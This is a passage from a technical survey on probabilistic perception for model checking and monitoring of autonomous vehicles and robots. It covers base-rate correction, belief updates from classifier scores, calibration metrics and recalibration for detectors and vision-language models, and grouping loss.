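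The detector is equally good in both rows. At a base rate of one half, the posterior happens to equal the detection rate, so an engineer who tests on balanced data may not notice that the two are different quantities. On a road where pedestrians are rare, most reports are false alarms, although the detector misses only one pedestrian in 20.

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not give the miss rate directly. Suppose a calibrated detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.9 in 100 images and 0.02 in another 900, and reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.5. The high-scoring images contain 90 pedestrians and the low-scoring ones contain 18. The detector therefore misses 18 of 108 pedestrians, or 17 per cent. An engineer who took the score of 0.9 as the detection rate would put the miss rate at 10 per cent. Over three independent looks, the probability of missing the pedestrian every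 time would be 0.0046, but the engineer would calculate 0.001.

An engineer can still calculate the detection rate from calibrated scores if they cover a representative set of images. The rate is the sum of the scores in the images with a report divided by the sum over all images, which is 90/108 in this example. The sum over all images must include the low scores, because the missed pedestrians are in the low-scoring images.

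### Correcting for a new base rate

The share of pedestrians in training and calibration data often differs from the share on the road. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, describes a medical version of this problem. If a study recruits equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, a classifier trained on its data treats the disease as if half the population had it.

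If the new base rates are known, the correction is simple. Multiply each class's score by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

new score of class i = (newᵢ / oldᵢ) · scoreᵢ / Σⱼ (newⱼ / oldⱼ) · scoreⱼ

For example, a classifier trained on balanced data might give "pedestrian" a score of 0.95 on a road where the base rate is 2 per cent. The pedestrian term is 0.95 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.038, and the "no pedestrian" term is 0.05 × 0.98/0.5 = 0.098. The corrected score is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.098), or 28 per cent, as in the table.

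*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction from the assumption that only the base rates change. That means images with pedestrians must look the same in both settings, and so must images without them. A quieter road may meet this condition, but fog does not because it changes the images. The original scores must also be good posteriors for the training conditions, since the correction does not fix scores that were already wrong.

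When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled images. Their procedure starts with the old base rates and corrects all the scores. It then averages the corrected scores for each class to get a new estimate of that class's base rate, and repeats both steps with the new estimates until they stop changing. In a test on artificial data, they trained a classifier on balanced classes and applied it where one class made up 10 per cent of the cases. The procedure estimated 14.7 per cent. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent using the true base rate.

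### Planning with posteriors

A planner that cannot observe the true state can use posteriors directly. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner receives only observations, such as camera images. The planner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. After each action, it predicts the next state from the dynamics, then adjusts the prediction to fit the new observation.

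The standard adjustment multiplies each state's predicted probability by P(z | s′), the probability of observing image z in state s′. Nobody can write down that probability for every possible camera image. By Bayes' rule, the planner can use P(s′ | z) / P(s′) instead, because the remaining factor, P(z), is the same for all states and cancels. Burkhart, Brandman and colleagues used this form in *The discriminative Kalman filter for nonlinear and non-Gaussian sequential Bayesian filtering* (2016) to infer a monkey's hand movements from the activity of 103 neurons. Predicting a few movement variables from many neurons was easier than predicting the neurons' activity from the movement, and one version of their filter had 27 per cent less error than a standard Kalman filter.

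Schäfers and colleagues apply the idea to images. Write f(s′ | z) for the classifier's score for state s′, and Pr(s′ | b, a) for the probability of s′ that the dynamics predict from belief b and action a. Their update is

b′(s′) = f(s′ | z) · Pr(s′ | b, a) / Σ_s″ f(s″ | z) · Pr(s″ | b, a)

Suppose the dynamics predict that a traffic light is red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, and the classifier gives red 0.3 and green 0.7. Multiplying the two values for each color gives 0.24 for red and 0.14 for green, which normalize to 0.63 and 0.37. The image has lowered the belief in red from 0.8 to 0.63, so red is still more likely than green.

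The researchers prove that this update matches the standard one if the classifier's output is the exact posterior. They also assume that the dynamics are known and that an image depends only on the visual part of the state. In their example, a camera image depends on the colour of the traffic light but not on whether an ambulance is approaching, which the car has to hear. The formula can also include other sensors, such as a microphone, if their observation models are known.

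The update omits the base rate P(s′) because Schäfers and colleagues assume that it is the same for every state. But a classifier trained on unbalanced data learns the base rates of that data, and the update then multiplies them in again with every image. The traffic-light photographs in their experiments come from a public collection that contains 904 red lights among 1,484 images, according to a description on Ecosyste.ms. Unless training rebalances the colours, an ideal classifier should give "red" a probability of 0.61 when the light is completely covered in snow.

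Such an image carries no information, so it should leave the belief unchanged. For simplicity, suppose the light is either red or not red, and the belief in red starts at 0.5. One snow-covered image raises that belief to 0.61, and three in a row raise it to 0.79 if the light stays the same. Dividing each score by its training base rate, as in the formula by Burkhart and colleagues, would keep the belief at 0.5.

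### Discounting uncertain predictions

Real classifiers do not output exact posteriors, so Schäfers and colleagues first recalibrate the scores with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled data. The fitted values were 1.222, 0.984 and 0.961 for their three image collections, so the scores changed modestly.

They then discount predictions that seem unreliable, using an uncertainty value u between 0 and 1. By default, u comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The threshold method ignores the classifier whenever u is above a limit, normally 0.1, and gives every state the same score. The belief then follows the dynamics and any other sensors. The weighted method mixes the scores with equal ones:

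adjusted score = u · (1 / number of states) + (1 − u) · original score

With three colours, a score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.71. If the uncertainty is 0.5 or more, this method also ignores the classifier.

The researchers tested the update on a road junction with a traffic light, a grid where each cell shows a different species of flower, and a frozen lake where an image shows the agent's position. The table gives average undiscounted rewards on clean images, where higher is better.

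| Task | True visual state known | Belief update | Classifier output used as the belief | Images ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | −3.32 | −3.57 | −3.41 | −15.4 |
| Flower grid | 57.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 24.3 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The update made the biggest difference on the flower grid, where the classifier was least accurate and knowledge of earlier positions could correct its mistakes. At the junction, using the classifier's output as the belief worked slightly better than the update.

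Schäfers and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the images with corrupted ones. Some had black and white specks that cut the classifier's accuracy to about 40 per cent, and others were pure noise. The belief update still performed well on the flower grid and the frozen lake. It did worse at the junction, where the classifier was often confident but wrong about noisy images. The uncertainty value does not identify such errors, so neither method gives them less weight.

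When many images were noisy, discounting with a strict threshold helped at the junction but hurt on the flower grid. The researchers suspect that even when the flower classifier was uncertain, it had narrowed the 25 species to a few, which is still useful information. The weighted method did well in both tasks without tuning. If the scores were exact posteriors, neither method would be needed, because an uninformative image would already leave the belief unchanged.

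### Verifying a design and monitoring one run

Verification before deployment covers every run that a design might produce. The images don't exist yet, so there is no posterior to compute, and the model checker has to use the observation model instead. In the braking chain, a pedestrian is present in every state, so the failure probability of 0.000125 applies only to approaches with a pedestrian. The probability for all approaches is this figure multiplied by the base rate of pedestrians. If a pedestrian is waiting on 2 per cent of approaches, the car fails to brake for one on 0.02 × 0.000125 of all approaches, or one in 400,000.

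Monitoring starts from the observations of a single run and estimates the current danger. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, describe an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with some error, and more accurately at close range. The monitor considers every path that could have produced the reports so far, and computes

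risk = Σ P(path | reports) · (risk in the last state of the path)

P(path | reports) is a posterior, but the monitor computes it by Bayes' rule from an observation model and the dynamics. Where the probabilities of the vehicle's behaviour are unknown, the monitor uses the behaviour that gives the highest risk.

The same reasoning applies to several reports at the crossing. One report from the detector with a 5 per cent error rate raises the probability of a pedestrian from the base rate of 2 per cent to 28 per cent. A second report raises it to 88 per cent and a third to 99 per cent, if the pedestrian stays put and the errors are independent.

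To account for uncertain dynamics, the monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns intervals for the transition probabilities from simulated runs and returns the highest risk under any model within them. If the true transition probabilities lie within these intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the exact probabilities would.

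The planner by Schäfers and colleagues needs both quantities. While acting, it has an image and uses the classifier's posterior. When planning ahead, it draws possible future images from labelled photographs of each state, which serve as an approximate observation model.

A video automaton describes a recording that already exists, so its input should be a posterior for each frame. The accuracy curve that Yang and colleagues fitted for Grounded-SAM approximates this posterior, but it depends on how common each object is in ImageNet. To use the curve on dashcam footage, an engineer would have to correct it for how often pedestrians and stop signs appear in that footage.

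## How closely do detector scores match observed frequencies on familiar data?

Researchers test whether scores are good posteriors by comparing them with labelled outcomes. Most of these tests use familiar data, meaning images from the same source as the training images, which is the easiest case for a detector.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on labelled images. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 per cent of those are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 50 per cent of those are correct.

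A reliability diagram plots the share of correct detections against confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This detector's points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5), lie below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. For bins m = 1, ..., M, with n_m of the n detections in bin m,

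ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|

In the example, this is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10.

A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores are uninformative. If the detector gave all 1,000 detections a score of 0.68, its ECE would be zero, because 680 of them are correct, but the scores would no longer separate the more reliable detections from the less reliable ones. A detector with a low ECE can also have calibration errors that matter in a safety analysis. If detections with a score of 0.99 are correct 98% of the time, the gap is only 0.01, but incorrect detections are twice as common as the score implies.

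The number of bins also affects the result. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out if they share a bin, which is more likely when there are few bins. Using many bins leaves so few predictions in each that chance creates gaps between confidence and observed accuracy. For example, if a detector is right 80 per cent of the time, its observed accuracy in a bin of ten detections differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. A perfectly calibrated detector could therefore appear to have an ECE of 0.10. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, among the networks they compared, the more accurate ones had either a higher or a lower ECE, depending on the number of bins.

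### Image classifiers since 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. The worry about overconfident networks goes back mainly to Guo and colleagues, who tested the larger networks of 2017 on six image datasets and four text datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE), computed with 15 bins, was usually between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network was more accurate than a small five-layer one, but its ECE was 0.165, compared with 0.05 for the smaller network.

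Guo and colleagues looked for causes by varying one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose when they increased depth or width, added batch normalisation (which standardises the signals between layers), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All of these choices were becoming common because they made networks more accurate or easier to train. The researchers did not claim to have proved causation.

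Their result describes the networks of that time. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which, unlike older image networks, do not use convolutions. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy, although it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE. The amount of training data made little difference. One network had an ECE of about 0.018 after recalibration whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million.

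*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three models from the next generation, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 against 81.8 per cent) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). On four medical image datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

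An engineer therefore cannot tell from a network's age or accuracy whether its scores are too high or too low. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine and other safety-critical fields. In model checking, whether underconfidence is preferable depends on the formula being checked. If the scores for "pedestrian" are too low, for example, a video automaton assigns too high a probability to the crossing staying empty.

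### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration methods use a calibration set to adjust the network's scores without changing the network itself. In the table, p is the original score, z is the logit, σ is the sigmoid function and q is the new score.

| Method | New score | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | q = σ(z/T), or the largest value of softmax(z/T) | scores that are generally too extreme or too cautious | errors that need a shift up or down |
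| Platt scaling | q = σ(az + b) | a wrong spread and a shift | errors that do not follow this curve |
| Isotonic regression | q = f(p), where f is the step function that never decreases and minimises Σ(f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)² | errors of any shape that keep the order of the scores | scores in the wrong order |
| Histogram binning | q = share of correct predictions in the bin that contains p | the average error in each bin | differences within a bin |

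In the formula for isotonic regression, yᵢ is 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 otherwise. Temperature and Platt scaling normally fit their parameters by minimising the log loss on the calibration set.

Suppose the scores of the 1,000 detections come from a sigmoid. A temperature of 1.58 turns 0.9 into the correct 0.8, but it turns 0.6 into 0.56, although only half of those detections are right. No temperature can turn 0.6 into 0.5, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number never gives zero. Platt scaling with a = 0.77 and b = −0.31 corrects both scores. Histogram binning and isotonic regression would replace them with 0.8 and 0.5. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling for two classes is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero.

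On data like the calibration set, all four methods usually reduce calibration error a lot. The table gives the ECE of two networks that Guo and colleagues tested.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

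Temperature scaling, the simplest method, worked best here. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method that mixes all the logits, has thousands of parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the calibration set and raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.255. Temperature scaling also works on newer networks. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, although a version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy did better.

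Isotonic regression poses a particular risk for model checking because it gives the highest range of scores a probability of exactly 1 if every prediction in that range is correct in the calibration set. But a detector that is wrong 5 per cent of the time gets 40 out of 40 predictions right about once in eight attempts. A probability of 1 has the same effect in a Markov chain as the upper cut-off in the video search tool. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on 15 tabular datasets with a measure of risky overconfidence. By that measure, scores were risky on six datasets before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling.

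Platt scaling is less reliable when its input is the score instead of the logit. Developers often discard many negative examples from an unbalanced training set, which multiplies the odds of a positive by a constant. This shifts the logit by a constant that b can undo, but it changes the score along a curve that a logistic function cannot match. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling on scores cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model after undersampling. It usually still improves the scores, so the remaining error is easy to overlook. The logistic map for Grounded-SAM also takes the score as its input.

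None of these methods can assign different probabilities to two predictions that have the same score. Suppose a score of 0.7 is right 90 per cent of the time for nearby pedestrians and 50 per cent of the time for distant ones. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, the new score will be 0.7 for both, which matches the average but is too low for nearby pedestrians and too high for distant ones.

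### What changes for object detectors

A classifier gives every image a score, and its answer is either right or wrong, but a detector produces a list of boxes, so there must be a rule for which ones count as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A detection normally counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

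This rule is much stricter for small objects. If a box 100 pixels wide is shifted 4 pixels sideways, its IoU is 0.92. The same shift gives a box 10 pixels wide an IoU of 0.43, and the detection counts as false even though the detector found a real pedestrian. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) found that the overlap test works poorly for tiny people in infrared drone images, and replaced it with a distance that does not depend on scale. *Beyond Classification* (2023) measured the calibration of common detectors at several overlap thresholds and object sizes. The detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had similar calibration errors on small objects, but FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized ones.

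Post-processing, the steps applied to a detector's raw output, also changes how often its detections are correct. Many detectors propose several boxes for one object, and non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Suppose a detector puts three boxes on one pedestrian, with scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Only one box can match the pedestrian, so one detection in three is correct before suppression, and the only one left afterwards is correct. Real detectors also make other mistakes, and *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that object scores were overconfident after post-processing. The highest score for each box was fairly well calibrated, but the scores for the other classes were not. Model checking may require one of those other scores, for example if the proposition is "pedestrian" and the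 detector's highest-scoring class is "cyclist".

Several measures take boxes into account. The most common is detection ECE (D-ECE). *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also computes it separately for different box positions and sizes. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which also accounts for how well the box fits. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) develops two variants of LaECE.

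| Measure | What a score of 0.8 should mean |
|---|---|
| D-ECE | 80 per cent of boxes with this score are correct |
| LaECE | the share of correct boxes, multiplied by their average IoU, is 0.8 |
| LaECE₀ | boxes with this score have an average IoU of 0.8, counting false alarms as zero |
| LaACE₀ | each box with this score has an IoU of 0.8 |

Kuzucu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars whose predicted boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. D-ECE is lowest if the scores are 1 and 0, because only the first box meets the IoU threshold, while LaECE₀ is lowest if the scores equal the IoUs. Neither pair of scores is obviously right for the statement "there is a car", since both boxes show a car.

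All four measures cover only the boxes that the detector reports. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists ignoring missed objects as a weakness of several detection measures. After recalibration, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate public detectors in 2024, found 77.3 per cent of the objects in its test images, and 89.9 per cent of its detections were correct. Even perfectly calibrated scores for those detections would not account for the 22.7 per cent of objects it missed. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) therefore measures calibration for each true object instead of each predicted box.

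### How well recalibration works for detectors

Before 2024, several studies concluded that adjusting scores after training worked poorly for detectors and that developers should change the training itself. *Cal-DETR* (2023), for example, reported better calibration than both temperature scaling and earlier training methods. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that these comparisons were unfair.

They found that the studies had usually fitted temperature scaling on a different collection of images from the one used in the test. The studies also computed D-ECE only for detections that scored above 0.3, which favoured some methods. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at this cut-off but lost at every other one tested. For one detector that had not been recalibrated, moving from 0.3 to a cut-off chosen for accuracy raised D-ECE from 0.128 to 0.150, although the boxes and scores were the same.

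Some of the miscalibration came from poor training. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the usual training recipe gave Deformable DETR a D-ECE of 0.138 and Cal-DETR 0.084. With larger images and four times as much training, Deformable DETR had the lower error, at 0.029 compared with 0.040 for Cal-DETR.

Kuzucu and colleagues then fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on images from the same source as the test images. The table shows their results for Deformable DETR on COCO, with the cut-off at 0.3.

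| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| no recalibration | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| Cal-DETR | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to whether the box is correct | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| isotonic regression, fitted to whether the box is correct | 0.013 | 0.157 |
| isotonic regression, fitted to overlap | 0.102 | 0.089 |

An average gap of about 0.01 is very good, but the same scores became worse by the LaECE measure. A score is therefore calibrated only for the definition of "correct" used to make the labels. The source of the calibration images also matters. Fitting isotonic regression on another collection, Objects365, gave a D-ECE of 0.142 on COCO, worse than with no recalibration.

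Isotonic regression also reduced calibration error across detector designs. For 14 detectors, LaECE₀ ranged from 0.106 to 0.344 before recalibration and from 0.067 to 0.089 after. Individual scores remained much less accurate than these averages. For Co-DETR, the calibrated score differed from a box's actual IoU by 0.193 on average.

### Detectors that accept any phrase

Kuzucu and colleagues included two phrase-driven, or open-vocabulary, detectors. Calibration lowered LaECE₀ from 0.138 to 0.077 for Grounding DINO, the detector inside Grounded-SAM, and from 0.130 to 0.077 for GLIP. These tests used COCO's fixed list of categories and a separate calibrator for each category. A video search tool has no fixed list, because its users can type any phrase.

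Prompt wording strongly affects the scores. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, ran Grounding DINO on the same large objects with increasingly general phrases. Across eight categories, the average score fell from 0.403 for specific phrases such as "a dog" to 0.194 for "an object". Both descriptions were true, so the lower score did not mean the object was less likely to be there. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that the same object in agricultural images could score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another.

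Object size also affects calibration. With the phrase held fixed, Soon and Hsieh found average scores of 0.180 for small objects and 0.520 for large ones. A calibrated detector would also give small objects lower scores, because they are harder to find, but this detector was underconfident for both sizes, by an average of 0.384 for small objects and 0.205 for large ones.

Those averages seem to count every bin equally. The ECE, which gives most weight to the many low-scoring detections, was only 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones. Judged by ECE alone, the scores look about equally good for both sizes. Soon and Hsieh applied a separate temperature to each size group, which lowered the ECE for small objects to 0.047. Their method needs no labels, but it promoted more false alarms, and average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476.

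"Calibration" can also mislead in this field. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, calibrating a detector only means trying cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and keeping the one with the best results.

### Vision-language models

NeuS-V and NeuS-QA measure a vision-language model's confidence by the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The model can also write a confidence score in its answer, such as "my confidence is 8/10". The two scores can differ, so calibrating one does not calibrate the other.

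Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested models that encode each movement as a few tokens. The robots always carry out the most likely movement, so the token probabilities do not describe a random choice. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and tested whether the result matched the share of tasks that the robot completed, using 22 combinations of models and simulated task sets with 500 trials each.

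ECE tended to be lower on tasks where the robot succeeded more often for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but the pattern was less clear for UniVLA and NORA. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that the tokens describe the next movement, not the outcome. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may have an obvious next movement but no chance of completing the task. The wording of the instruction also affected calibration. Averaging the confidence over 20 versions of the same instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent.

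*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 by having them answer questions about images and videos and state how confident they were. Most were poorly calibrated, with an ECE above 0.25, usually because they were overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, GPT-4.1 was right 65 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.321. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image while it reasons, was right 73.7 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.047. But on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, o3's ECE was 0.242.

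Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. One approach rewards a model for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty of (c − y)², where c is its stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is lowest when c = p. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, built on this idea by training models to state separate confidences for visual perception and for reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one (0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45). Over 13 benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the larger 8B model.

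In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined what this stated confidence responds to. They replaced a model's written description of an image with a different one and measured how much its confidence changed. The change was negligible in about 40 per cent of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82 to 90 per cent after Xiao and colleagues' training. Hiding all of the model's reasoning resulted in higher confidence than hiding only part of it.

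The image stayed visible in these tests, so the confidence could still have reflected what it showed. But Yang and colleagues also cite work by Du and colleagues (2026) in which stated confidence barely changed when the image was degraded. A model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking each answer. Such a score would be of little use for a video automaton, because the probability of "pedestrian" has to change when the pedestrian leaves the frame.

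## What is a calibrated score the frequency of?

Suppose recalibration has worked perfectly, and exactly 90 per cent of the images that a detector scores 0.9 for "pedestrian" show a pedestrian. The 0.9 is a frequency across all the images with that score. But a transition in a Markov chain belongs to one state, which the car reaches at a certain point in a run. The score is the right probability for that transition only if the images the car meets in that state are typical of all those scored 0.9.

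### The reference class problem

A case usually belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 spectators, only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent based on all spectators, 10 per cent based on the former Boy Scouts and 33 per cent based on the Canadians. Using the group of Canadian former Boy Scouts does not help, because Alfred is its only member.

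An image from a car's camera also belongs to many groups. It may be among the images scored 0.9, those taken at dusk and those taken just after the car braked. Adding detail makes the group more relevant but smaller. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes an insurer who wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. The insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, but Sam will be the only match left if the insurer adds enough details.

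A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so a group of identical images has one member and a frequency of 0 or 1. Engineers therefore can't observe the posterior given the whole image as a frequency and have to approximate it with the frequency in a larger group. Calibration uses the group of images with the same score.

### Calibrated scores can hide large differences

The group of images that share a score can be so broad that its frequency is useless. A detector that gives every image the base rate as its score is calibrated but uninformative. With a base rate of 2 per cent, a video automaton built from five frames would give a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.10 that a pedestrian appears, whether the crossing is crowded or empty.

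Dawid gives a similar example in which it rains every second day. A forecaster who always announces a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who always predicts correctly. Checking only the odd-numbered days reveals the difference, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test checks every group of days that the forecaster's information could pick out, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. The forecasts of any two forecasters who use the same information and pass this test must converge in the long run. These probabilities still depend on the information used, and in most cases nobody can compute them.

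An informative score can also combine very different cases. Suppose that half of the images scored 0.9 are taken in daylight, where 99 per cent of them show a pedestrian, and half at dusk, where 81 per cent do. The average is 90 per cent, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that a car passes five crossings on one trip, the detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 at each, and the requirement is that all five reports are correct. Half of such trips take place in daylight and half at dusk, and errors at different crossings are independent given the light.

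| What the engineer calculates | Probability that all five reports are right |
|---|---|
| product of the scores, 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |
| a trip in daylight, 0.99⁵ | 0.95 |
| a trip at dusk, 0.81⁵ | 0.35 |
| average over all trips | 0.65 |

The product of the scores is wrong for both kinds of trip and for the average. It would be correct if the light changed at random between crossings, so that each look was an independent draw from all the images scored 0.9. On a real trip, all five looks come from the same half of those images.

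The scores can also underestimate the probability of failure. If a failure requires all five reports to be wrong, the scores give a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The average over trips is about 12 in 100,000, almost entirely because of the trips at dusk.

### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of error, which statisticians call grouping loss. Let S be the score and let Y be 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. Q is the true posterior for the image, and C is the average of Q over all images with the same score. For a yes-or-no question, the average squared error of the scores splits into three parts:

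E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The detector's loss has three parts. The first is the calibration loss, which recalibration can remove. The second is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true posteriors vary among images with the same score. The third would remain even if the detector output the exact posterior.

In the daylight and dusk example, the three parts are 0, 0.0081 and 0.0819, which add up to 0.09. If the true posterior were 0.9 in every image, the parts would be 0, 0 and 0.09, with the same total. An engineer who measures only the squared error and the ECE therefore cannot distinguish these two detectors. Yet with the grouping loss of 0.0081, the probability of success over five looks is 0.95 in daylight and 0.35 at dusk.

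Since nobody can observe Q, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take images with similar scores, split them into regions and compare how often the network is right in each. For example, if images scored 0.7 split into two halves with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01. They use one part of the data to find the regions, with a decision tree on the network's internal features, and measure accuracy on the rest.

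"Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks" reports tests of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Grouping loss arises when images with the same score have different probabilities of being classified correctly. The networks had little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most had a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Isotonic regression calibrated one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, on average, but the network stayed strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another, because recalibration cannot separate images that have the same score.

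The result for ordinary photographs is encouraging for detectors that work on familiar data. But a lower bound near zero cannot rule out grouping loss, since the tree may not include the split that would reveal it. An engineer who suspects a particular split, such as daylight versus dusk, can test it by measuring calibration separately on each side.

### The controller affects which images come next

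In a closed loop, the frequency in a group can change even if the detector and the world stay the same. Suppose the car's camera takes pictures at a fixed rate, and the engineer measured calibration on drives at constant speed. A new controller halves the car's speed at dusk, so the camera takes twice as many pictures on each dusk approach. Of the images scored 0.9, the share from dusk rises from half to two-thirds, and the share that show a pedestrian falls from 90 to 87 per cent. A detector that gave scores of 0.99 in daylight and 0.81 at dusk would have stayed calibrated.

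Control researchers have known about this problem for some time. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) points out that a controller built from data collected with another controller will meet different observations from those in the data. Codevilla, López and colleagues found a related gap in tests of complete driving systems. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), they showed that two models with identical prediction errors on recorded data can differ dramatically in how well they drive. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is still unclear how well current tests on recordings reflect performance on the road.

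Calibration can itself cause the shift. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked with a robot that walks through rooms full of chairs and uses a detector to draw boxes around the chairs. To make the detector safer, they enlarged its boxes by an amount calculated from labelled rooms. But a robot that sees larger boxes takes different routes and views the chairs from different angles, so measurements made along its old routes no longer apply.

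To solve this, they found the enlargement each calibration room needed at the worst of a fixed set of viewing positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every level they tested. A version that averaged over positions exceeded the limit every time. The controller's influence may explain only part of this difference, because the test counted a whole trial as a failure if the robot missed an obstacle at any point, and a limit on the average over positions does not control the rate of such trials.

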